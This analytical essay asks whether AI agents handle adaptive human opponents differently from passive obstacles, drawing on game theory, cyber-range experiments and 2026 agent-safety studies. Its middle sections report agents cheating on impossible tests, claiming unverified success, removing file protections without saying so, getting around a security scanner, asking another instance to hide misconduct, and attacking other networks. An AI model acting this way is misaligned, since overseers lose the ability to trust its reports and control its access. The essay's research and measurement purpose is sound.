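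An attentive opponent will see the run of heads and switch to tails, after which the agent loses a coin every round. Alternating heads and tails also fails once the opponent spots the pattern. Even a random mix of 60% heads and 40% tails loses an average of 20 coins per 100 rounds to someone who knows the mix and always plays tails. This loss is the strategy's *exploitability*, the amount it loses to an opponent who knows it and plays the best reply. Some training methods aim to reduce it. Only an even, unpredictable mix has an exploitability of zero, and people find that mix hard to produce. In experiments they switch sides too often, so practised players can guess their next choice more than half the time.

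The even mix is safe, but it wins nothing from the opponent with the 60/40 habit. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) makes the same point with a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of a long series and paper for the second. A player who mixes evenly breaks even on average, whereas one who played paper throughout would win every game in the first half and draw the rest. An agent that doesn't know what kind of opponent it has must therefore choose between the safe mix and exploiting a pattern at the risk of becoming predictable itself.

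Repeating whatever worked yesterday is a sensible habit with tools. It also gives an opponent a pattern to prepare for.

### Choosing a road when someone is waiting

Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, study a practical version of this problem. A planner called Blue chooses a vehicle's route across a real road network while an opponent called Red, who has a limited budget, simultaneously chooses which stretches to attack. Each attack on a bridge or similar structure along the route halves Blue's chance of getting through, and each attack on an ordinary stretch cuts it by a fifth.

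In the first scenario, Blue drives from Miramar to Carlsbad in Southern California, and Red has the largest budget tested. The fastest route has 15 exposed stretches, and Red can attack five of them, which leaves Blue a 3% chance of success. Choosing a fixed route with Red in mind raises that to 10%. Choosing at random among several routes, with carefully calculated probabilities, also makes Blue unpredictable and raises the chance to about 70%.

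The gain from randomising depends on the map. On a longer journey across sparser country, where traffic has to pass through bottlenecks, randomising raised the chance from 1.6% to only 29%, and no fixed route did better than the fastest one. In a scenario set in eastern Ukraine, the chance was 8% on the fastest route, 20% on a fixed route that took Red into account, and just over 70% with randomising.

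The figures for fixed routes are based on Red already knowing the route, which is reasonable for a convoy that uses the same road every week but too pessimistic for its first trip. They also come from a simulation of single encounters, in which nobody learns from one trip to the next. Randomising works best when Blue knows how strong Red is. In the Ukrainian scenario, a planner who prepared for the weakest Red and met the strongest got through 42% of the time, compared with 71% for one who had judged Red correctly.

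Preparing for an opponent who isn't there can also make results worse. Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, simulated a traveller who collects payoffs at junctions on a six-by-six grid and pays to use the roads between them. At each turn, an opponent could cut the payoff at one neighbouring junction by 30%. Roads cost roughly half of what junctions paid, so a cut of that size removed more than half the profit from a visit. The opponent reduced the traveller's average net reward from about 70 to between 30 and 40. Planning for the opponent won back only about 5 points, and planning for one who didn't exist lost about as many. This gives some support to Wiener's worry that a detective's suspicion would be wasted in a laboratory, at least for a simple opponent.

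### What the theory of learning adds

An administrator who closes a route permanently resembles the adversary that Arora and colleagues used to show that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret, because in both cases an early mistake can't be undone. Learning becomes possible again if the adversary has limited memory. Arora and colleagues compare this with Ryabko and Hutter's proof that a learner can eventually master environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. A forgetful opponent allows such recovery, as does a route that reopens after a week. The guarantee Arora and colleagues proved for limited memory is still weaker than the one against an adversary that doesn't react, and they could not say whether a better algorithm would close that gap. Dekel and colleagues later proved that none could, according to Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive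 Adversaries*.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora extend the theory to tasks with several steps, where the opponent can respond to the learner's whole policy, meaning its rule for acting in every situation. In these tasks, limiting the opponent's memory is no longer enough to make learning manageable. Even an opponent that remembers only the learner's current policy, and always applies the same rule to it, can force the learner to test policies more or less one by one, because a small change in policy can draw a completely different response. With two actions, ten situations and five steps, there are 2^50 fixed policies, or about a quadrillion. Learning becomes manageable if the opponent is "consistent", meaning it responds similarly to similar policies. Many human defenders are probably consistent, but a defender who doesn't want an intruder to learn her habits has a reason not to be.

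### Puzzles and games

Complexity theory approaches the question by measuring how much computation perfect play requires as a problem grows. In *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Demaine and Hearn survey the results and describe Constraint Logic, a framework for directly comparing puzzles and games. The basic puzzle is a network of arrows, each with a weight of 1 or 2. The player tries to reverse one particular arrow by reversing arrows one at a time, while keeping the total incoming weight at every junction at 2 or more. *Toward a General Theory of Motion Planning Complexity* (2018) describes the two-player version, in which each arrow belongs to Black or White and the players take turns reversing their own.

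| | One player | Two players |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of moves | NP-complete (Minesweeper) | PSPACE-complete (Othello) |
| No such limit | PSPACE-complete (Rush Hour) | EXPTIME-complete (chess, Go) |

The named games are examples of each class, generalised to boards of any size. For an NP-complete puzzle, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but the known methods may take exponential time, and most theorists think these problems are harder than NP-complete ones. For EXPTIME-complete games, every method provably needs exponential time in the worst case.

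A game against an opponent is harder to plan than a puzzle because the plan has to include an answer to every possible reply. The solution to a five-move puzzle is a list of five moves, but if an opponent has ten possible replies to each of those moves, the plan has to cover 100,000 lines of play.

Removing the limit on length also makes a one-player puzzle harder, putting it in the same class as a two-player game of limited length. For example, the one-player sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour is in the same class as Othello. By this measure, a long enough task with passive obstacles can be as hard as a short contest with a person. These results concern perfect play on the hardest boards, so we can infer little from them about a competent agent in ordinary situations. They also apply only to games in which both players see everything, so they leave out the uncertainty about being watched that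 mattered so much in the retry model.

### The opponent as part of the environment

A formal argument also supports treating opponents like obstacles if they follow a fixed policy. In the words of *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), "the opponents can be considered part of the world". Suppose an administrator locks a folder on 30% of days, chosen at random, and an unlocked folder opens on 90% of requests. A request then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. An agent that makes one request a day faces the same problem as it would with a server that fails 37% of the time. In general, averaging over the opponent's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives an ordinary single-agent problem. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) concludes that single-agent learning methods are sufficient in this case, but lose their guarantees when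 the other agents are learning too.

In the routing problem, methods for passive obstacles can handle much of the planning against an adaptive opponent. Once Red's probabilities are fixed, Blue can add the expected damage to the length of each road and run the kind of shortest-path program that a satellite navigation system uses. Černý and colleagues find their randomised plans by starting with a few routes and a few plans of attack, and working out the best mix for each side. They then compute each side's best reply to the other's current mix, add these replies to the options, and repeat until neither side can gain much by changing. Each of Blue's replies comes from ordinary route-finding against a fixed opponent, but a separate calculation has to keep updating Red's response.

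The scheme also covers an opponent whose fixed rule depends on past events, if the description of the situation includes the history. But the problem may then become hopeless. Liu and colleagues prove that such an opponent can imitate any problem with hidden information, and that a learner who sees only the opponent's actions may need a number of attempts that doubles with each step of the task. For example, an administrator might grant access only to someone who makes 30 yes-or-no choices in one particular pattern, and never say which choice was wrong. Her rule is as fixed as a lock's combination, but there are about a billion patterns to try. The difficulty comes from the hidden information, which can exist without any opponent.

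A learning opponent also follows some procedure, so a large enough model of the environment can in principle include it. But an agent can learn that procedure by ruling out alternatives only if it gives the true one some probability from the start. This is difficult when both sides are trying to learn each other's procedures, because each procedure then contains a search through possibilities that include the other. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the grain of truth problem.

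*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) offers a solution that relies on a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It answers at random where a definite answer would create a contradiction. Such an oracle is computable only in the limit, meaning that a procedure can approach the right answers through successive guesses, but there is no way to tell when it has reached them. The single formalism therefore still applies when two agents model each other, but no real agent can carry it out exactly.

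This equivalence rules out one argument for two capacities, that opponents are a kind of thing a general learner cannot represent. But it gives little reason to expect skill to transfer, because the same formalism covers chess, plumbing and flying a helicopter, and we don't expect a good plumber to be able to fly a helicopter. Learning by trial and error also requires enough attempts to learn from. In matching pennies, an agent needed about 100 rounds to be fairly confident that its opponent had a 60/40 habit. It would get about four attempts against an administrator who notices one failure in five, so most of what it knew about her would have to come from elsewhere.

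## What do AI agents do when a restriction blocks ordinary work?

Most obstacles agents meet at work are passive, so agents can retry as often as their budget allows. Researchers have measured what agents do when something is broken and when a fixed rule blocks them.

### Broken and changing surroundings

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five language models in a grid game with unreliable surroundings. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees only nearby squares, some of them incorrectly, and some of its moves fail at random. The game changes conditions every 25 turns, moves the agent to another square every 50, and makes its actions less reliable every 100. A few squares follow hidden rules that the agent can learn only by experiment. All these obstacles are passive, though many of them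 change.

Each model played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro won half its games on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 48% to 26%. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, won one of its 150 games. It was persistent but didn't find out what it was dealing with, and it used up most of its energy by spending many of its early turns interacting with whatever was in front of it. The other models tended to look around first.

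The ranking of the other four changed with the size of the grid. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka think each model's strategy suits some kinds of uncertainty better than others. They may be right, but some of the changes could be luck, because a model with a long-run win rate of 40% will quite often win as few as 33% or as many as 47% of 50 games. Their follow-up tests, which varied one condition at a time, used only five games per setting.

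In the 2025 workshop paper *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues tried to measure persistence separately from adaptability and dexterity. They wrote short, computer-generated tests for these abilities and compared models' results with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. Scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. The predictions had large error bars. Even if the correlations hold up, they don't show that adaptability contributes separately to coding skill, because a model that is better at most things will do better on both kinds of test. The paper also doesn't use "adaptability" to mean coping with an opponent who changes tactics in response.

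Agents also sometimes stop before the work is done. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine models on 69 programming projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. The models often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole project. When they failed, they often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

### Carrying on after the evidence is in

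In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced twelve kinds of problem into 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks. Some cleared after a retry or two, but there were others the agent could not fix without outside help, such as a source folder it couldn't write to. For each of these lasting problems, the researchers defined how much an agent had to see before it had enough evidence about what was wrong. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

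When a problem needed outside help, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about seven and a half steps on average. They could then have submitted the work as unverified, but they made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34% of runs continued until the budget ran out. This does little harm when the obstacle is a locked folder. But if an administrator were reading the logs and had a one in twenty chance of noticing each call, she would notice at least one of the 39 about 86% of the time.

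In 3.9% of these runs, the agent also tried something unsafe, such as reading protected credentials or disabling a test it was supposed to pass. Chen and colleagues counted both failed and successful attempts, all of which came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. They conclude that over-persistence drives the unsafe attempts, but the differences between models suggest a weaker link. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped before the budget ran out, yet it tried something unsafe in 4.1% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 used up the budget in well over half of its runs but tried unsafe things less often than Sol. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate of unsafe attempts, at 18%.

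The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe attempts after the evidence was available fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Much of the persistence seems to have come from agents treating a finished task as the only acceptable result. However, one small model rarely used the tool, and in ten other runs, agents handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared after another try.

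These problems imitated faults, but to an agent many of them look just like restrictions. A folder may be read-only because of an installation mistake or because somebody wanted to protect it. *Permission Denied* (2026) put coding agents under a deliberately strict security policy, and 675 of 2,051 runs met at least one refusal. Runs that hit a limit on network access averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit a limit on privileges. The paper attributes the difference mostly to persistence, though it warns that its comparisons don't establish causes. Five of the 88 tasks produced half of the refusals.

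Agents were more restrained in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which compared written rules with blocks that a program enforces. Agents tried to cross an enforced block in 5 of the 90 steps that had one. All five attempts failed, and all came from the same pairing of agent software and model. In the part of the experiment where the agent's path was blocked, the agent stopped and reported the refusal in all 15 runs under each of two conditions.

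### Tests that can only be passed by cheating

Experiments measure more cleanly what agents do with a rule. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered coding tasks so that a test contradicted the written description of what the program should do. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone. In the strictest version of the instructions, they also told the models to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheated.

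Zhong and colleagues made coding tasks impossible by changing one expected answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76% of those built from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those built from short programming puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of puzzles whose tests contradicted each other when the instructions were loose, and on 1% when they were strictest. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter wording only reduced its rate from 66% to 54%. Letting it end the task by flagging the problem for a person reduced the rate to 9%. The same option reduced the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

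Across all the models, allowing several submissions with feedback also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It raised honest success on the normal tasks from 80% to 83%.

Rates vary a good deal between benchmarks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often agents exploit the scoring of a task, they ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 runs that had passed existing benchmarks. They counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed that the agent had a concrete way to game the test, deliberately chose to use it, and affected or meant to affect the grade. Language models judged the runs. Two of the researchers separately labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31,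 and the models' judgements matched theirs on all 31.

The table covers one coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It includes only tasks that the compared models had passed, and a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt cheated.

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% of 49 tasks | Fable 5: 73% of 49 | Fable 5.1: 11% of 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% of 104 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% of 104 | GPT-6 Astra: 0% of 96 |

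Differences in which tasks the newest models passed don't fully explain the fall in the last column, since Fable 5 had cheated on two thirds of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues still don't attribute the fall to better alignment. In most violations, the agent had found a solution that the benchmark left accessible, and access to those solutions may have differed between the runs of older and newer models. The accessible solutions also limit what the peak shows, because leaving an answer accessible is hardly a restriction unless the agent knows it isn't supposed to look.

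The researchers repaired three tasks as part of the audit. In one, they blocked the recorded route to a withheld test, but another copy of the test remained, and one of seven new attempts read it. After they removed that copy, no attempt reached the test. As with the bank's cash machines, each agent faced an unchanging defence that people repaired later.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that cheating made one of its main measurements, the time horizon, unusable. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on its standard agent software. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.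 Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these figures robust. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI itself also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, the safety document it published with GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World.

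The spread between the three horizons is relevant to Soares's claim that ability at long tasks goes with wanting things. Sol looks more than twenty times as capable if a test's rules are treated as obstacles to get past than if they are treated as part of the task. An agent's record of completing long tasks may therefore partly reflect its getting past restrictions.

### Why did the agent go past the rule?

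An agent that bypasses a restriction may have failed to recognise it as a rule, forgotten it, or understood it but put the task first. It may also have reasoned about the people who set the rule, including what they would notice and how they would react. The same log of actions can fit any of these explanations, but only reasoning about people is directly relevant to how skilled the agent is against people who oppose it.

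OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, involving an internal model working on a public benchmark. Its users had told it to post results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly. The model spent an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on outside access, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. According to OpenAI, they generally stopped at such barriers and returned to the user, whereas this one often kept trying.

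Two sets of instructions conflicted, so the model may not have recognised that its users' instruction took priority. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs and that training them to remember led to better conduct, which suggests that some of the unwanted actions came from losing track of a rule. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) describes more ordinary failures of this sort, in which coding agents acted before reading the relevant files and changed more than anyone had asked. The pattern of violations depended more on the tools each agent had than on the underlying model, which we wouldn't expect if the model had decided to defy somebody.

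A second incident at OpenAI fits the explanation that the model ranked the task above the rule. After an automated scanner blocked one of its actions, the model found a way around the scanner and said in its reasoning and to its user that it was doing so, so it had clearly recognised the restriction. Working out what the scanner would miss took some skill, but the scanner applied a fixed rule and couldn't learn from the attempt. If the model had been trying to outmanoeuvre people, telling the user would have worked against it.

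An agent's motives are harder to interpret when it doesn't report bypassing a restriction. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that was revising a large program and found it couldn't edit a file. The project's instructions contained a policy on protected files. The agent correctly identified the file as read-only, removed the protection and made its edit, but never mentioned removing the protection. In a contrasting example, an agent described the change it wanted to make, offered to prepare it for someone with permission, and stopped. The first agent can't have mistaken the protection for a technical fault. But it may have left the protection out of its report because it wanted to hide the change, or because it thought this was a detail nobody would care about.

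There is some evidence that agents reason about people. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation, and OpenAI's incidents with the model included attempts to get another instance of it to conceal evidence of misconduct. For its Frontier Risk Report on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR also collected cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Its list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, now has 44 cases. In 25 of these, the agent went beyond its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

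These counts don't measure how common such behaviour is. METR chose 18 of the incidents from more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations because they looked interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misconduct, and it notes that companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents. The skill of the deception also varies widely. To mislead someone who may read a report later, an agent has to guess what they will check, but not how they would react once suspicious, which is the harder part of dealing with an administrator.

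METR finds it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, and says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, the fall to zero for GPT-6 Astra in the benchmark audit could reflect better conduct, fewer exposed answers or better concealment. The audit cannot rule out concealment, although an agent that copied a solution would have to keep this out of a complete record of its actions.

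After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for independent investigations into the "motives" behind serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would rerun the models in similar situations, read complete records and, ideally, remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These experiments could distinguish between the three explanations much better than a log can. For example, if reminding an agent of a rule makes it comply, it had probably lost track of the rule.

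### Willingness without skill

People who worry about takeover can reply that this sets too high a standard for the evidence. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule has acted against the wishes of the person who wrote it, whether or not it could have beaten that person in a contest. A takeover would require willingness as well as ability. Static restrictions may even test willingness better than live defenders do, because an agent that stops when a defender appears may have judged that it would lose.

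The reply is right about cases like the protected file, where the record shows that the agent knew about the lock. It doesn't apply to agents that edited too much because they hadn't read the instructions. Willingness also varies between models. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a way to hand over the problem, GPT-5.6 Sol no longer made any unsafe attempts after the evidence was available, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still did in 24 runs. Sol seems to have been willing to overstep only when it had no acceptable way to stop, which is a real fault but well short of a settled readiness to override people.

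These agents also overrode mostly minor wishes, and they did so to finish work that people had given them. Christiano's point about prompts applies here, since an agent that breaks a rule to finish its user's task may still drop the task as soon as the user says so. It would be more worrying if a developer told the agent that they had locked the file on purpose, and the agent then unlocked it anyway.

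## How much harder does a task become when someone defends against it?

One way to measure a defender's effect is to have an agent attack the same computer network with and without a defender. Researchers do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison.

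The attacker in every defended session was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. On two of the networks, which had 6 and 30 machines, the attacker had an hour to capture hidden files called flags. The other two were professional training exercises with no time limit. One imitated a technology company, and the other linked a healthcare provider with a government agency. In these exercises, the researchers counted how many machines the attacker gained full control of.

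The table gives the researchers' main comparison, using the most effective defence on the two flag networks.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
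| Two organisations | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 in 6 h 53 min | 0 in 4 h 39 min |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the results on both flag networks as a fall from 100% to 0%, although the attacker had captured only two thirds of the flags on the larger one. They also say that defenders held attackers to between 0 and 55%, but that range omits some of their results. When a single defender guarded one machine, the attacker entered through an identical, unguarded machine and still captured four of the six flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the large one.

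On the company network, alias2-mini spotted the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours. But alias2-mini changed no passwords, and four hours in, it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker ended with as many machines as when nobody was defending, so early detection didn't help without an effective response.

### Hardening or response?

A defender can make a network harder to attack by closing weak points in advance, which security specialists call hardening, or by watching the attacker and responding. Hardening produces a stronger passive obstacle, and only the response is adaptive opposition. In the retry model, hardening lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, while watching raises the chance that somebody notices a failed attempt.

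On the flag networks, most of the effect seems to have come from hardening. The most effective defenders finished their initial work within about 15 minutes, and often within five. Without a defender, the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag on the small network and 22 on the large one, so the restrictions were in place before it would normally have succeeded. On the large network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, even though they had been instructed to keep services running. Doing the same at a company would have stopped the company's own work along with the attack.

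On the two-organisation network, Opus noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker then spent six hours failing to get around the block. However, alias2-mini got the same result without ever noticing the attacker. It had put its firewall rules on its own machine and was watching a part of the network that the attacker never reached. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the network's existing protections, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated guesses. The alias2-mini session was close to having no defender, so Opus's response may have added little to those protections.

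Comparing 16 machines with none also means comparing very different amounts of time. With no defender, the attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions. Its first session lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, about as long as the one against alias2-mini, and gave it control of three machines, all firewalls. Three against zero is a fairer comparison, and with only one session against each defending model, the difference could easily be luck. But the researchers ended both defended sessions because the attacker had stopped making progress, so more time might not have helped it.

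The company network results have similar problems. The reported 45% fall in compromised machines uses as its baseline the more successful of the attacker's two undefended sessions. In the other, the attacker ended with six machines, the same number as in the defended session, partly because some workstations crashed. The threefold slowdown is based on the length of the whole session, but the attacker had the credentials of every account in the company's main system after about four and a half hours.

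Opus had changed the company's passwords, and the attacker found a new one in monitoring records that Opus had left poorly protected. The attacker had also used this monitoring system when nobody was defending the network. It may have shown skill against an opponent, or it may just have looked again in a place that had been useful before.

In the training exercises, the defender started 30 minutes early with a full map of the network and administrator passwords for its machines. Real defenders also know their own networks, but they rarely get half an hour's notice of an attack. The attacker was noisy. Although it was instructed to work slowly and not to repeat failed commands, the defender recorded 6,192 password guesses on the company network. The researchers think this noise made the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a quieter intruder.

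When the defender blocked its intended targets, the attacker sometimes targeted the platform running the exercise or the defender's machine instead. In one session it read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, because the two agents shared a computer. The researchers had to separate the agents and explicitly rule out some targets. The attacker was persistent and could exploit a careless setup, but finding a file of passwords doesn't require predicting what the defender will do next.

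All nine authors work for Alias Robotics, whose software ran the agents, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two training exercises. The paper declares no competing interests. However, the researchers did publish the detailed results needed to check their headline figures, and these results are the main reason to doubt those figures.

### How to separate the two effects

A clearer experiment would give the attacker the same amount of time in four conditions: with no defender, with a defender who hardens the network and then leaves, with one who can only respond to the attack, and with one who does both. Defenders would have to keep essential services running. About 40 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 20%.

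A defender who stays has more time to improve the network than one who leaves, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of responding to the attacker. Researchers could address this by recording a defender's actions in one session and replaying them at the same times against a new attacker. The network would change just as often, but the changes would not depend on what the new attacker did. If attackers did worse against the live defender than against the recording, the difference would measure the value of responding.

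Researchers could test how much adaptation adds to persistence alone by running two attackers against the same live defender, one that adapts to the defender's decisions and one that doesn't. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes an automated attacker of the second kind. It retries after failures, switches methods and tries to regain access after the defender removes it, but it cannot observe the defender's decisions or change its strategy in response. It also can't tell a deliberate block from a connection that timed out. The paper calls defending against an adaptive attacker an open problem.

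### Contests between agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran attack-and-defence contests in which AI agents had to break into each other's systems while protecting their own. According to the summary in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, they found no statistically significant difference between how well the agents attacked and defended, but a modest advantage for either could easily have gone undetected. The contests used a commercial service that its owner has since discontinued, so other researchers can't repeat them.

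*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), by several of the same researchers, describes 20-minute matches across ten machines. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent per machine, and the two shared information. A model called alias1 played against OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

When two teams attack each other's machines and defend their own, both can respond to the other, so the match is closer to adaptive opposition than a range with no defender. But the match has no undefended baseline, so its score doesn't measure how much difficulty the defenders added. A team might win because it attacked well or because its opponent defended badly. A twenty-minute match also leaves little time to study an opponent's habits.

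### People defending a network

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines. The attacker was an automated tool, not a language model, and each attack lasted two hours. Simulated employees sent emails and opened files in the background, which produced false alarms.

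Defenders could only shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. Both disrupted work, so the researchers scored each defender by adding this disruption to the damage done by the attacker. One version of the attacker explored widely, and another focused on the fastest route to a payroll machine. The table shows the average score when simulated employees were present; lower is better.

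| Defender | Exploring attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule that acts on alerts | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Best trained agent | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

People defending against the exploring attacker reduced the total harm, including disruption from their own actions, by about three quarters, and the damage from the attack itself by 83%. Because they could not repair weak points or change passwords, this is better evidence for the value of noticing and responding than anything in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They reduced the damage from the direct attacker by only 26%, and the disruption they caused cancelled out that gain.

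Only five people with experience of log analysis took part, two against the exploring attacker and three against the direct one. A configuration mistake also put the attacker's starting machine beyond the defenders' reach, so nobody could remove the attacker from the network completely. The comparison still shows that a defence can reduce an attacker's damage but fail overall. The most aggressive trained agent halved the direct attacker's damage, but its total cost was more than four times that of doing nothing.

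Nyberg and colleagues also report a mistake that shows why an undefended baseline matters. For several rounds, they thought the defenders were blocking their attack tool, when a fault was stopping it from working properly. They discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those against a defender that did nothing. After that, they started each day by running the attacker alone to check that it could still succeed.

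How much a defender hinders an attack also depends on the attacker. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, trained attackers and defenders separately in simulations modelled on data from an emulated network. The defenders did much worse against the trained attacker than against simpler ones. Tests against a familiar attack tool may therefore overestimate how well a defence will hold against an agent that finds better routes.

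### What capability figures leave out

Measures of AI ability usually leave out opponents. METR's time horizon, for example, counts an eight-hour task as eight hours whether or not anyone is trying to stop the person doing it, so a longer horizon doesn't by itself show that an AI is better at overcoming opposition.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models exceeded that trend. These figures come from a narrow set of tasks, and AISI measures whole attacks separately on its cyber ranges.

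In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a small and weakly defended company network called The Last Ones. AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the most capable models. In July, AISI said its ranges still had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. An agent could therefore make thousands of noisy attempts without lowering its score, as long as one eventually worked.

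AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on it and expected it to resist every model released in 2026. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

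In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports totals of 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had to find their own login credentials.

These results show that the newest models can overcome a heavily hardened network, so the hardening that stopped Opus 4.6 in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* may not stop them, except where it made every server unreachable. But Zero Energy doesn't test them against people who respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security operations centre, the team that normally watches for intruders, and no person or AI responding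 to incidents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

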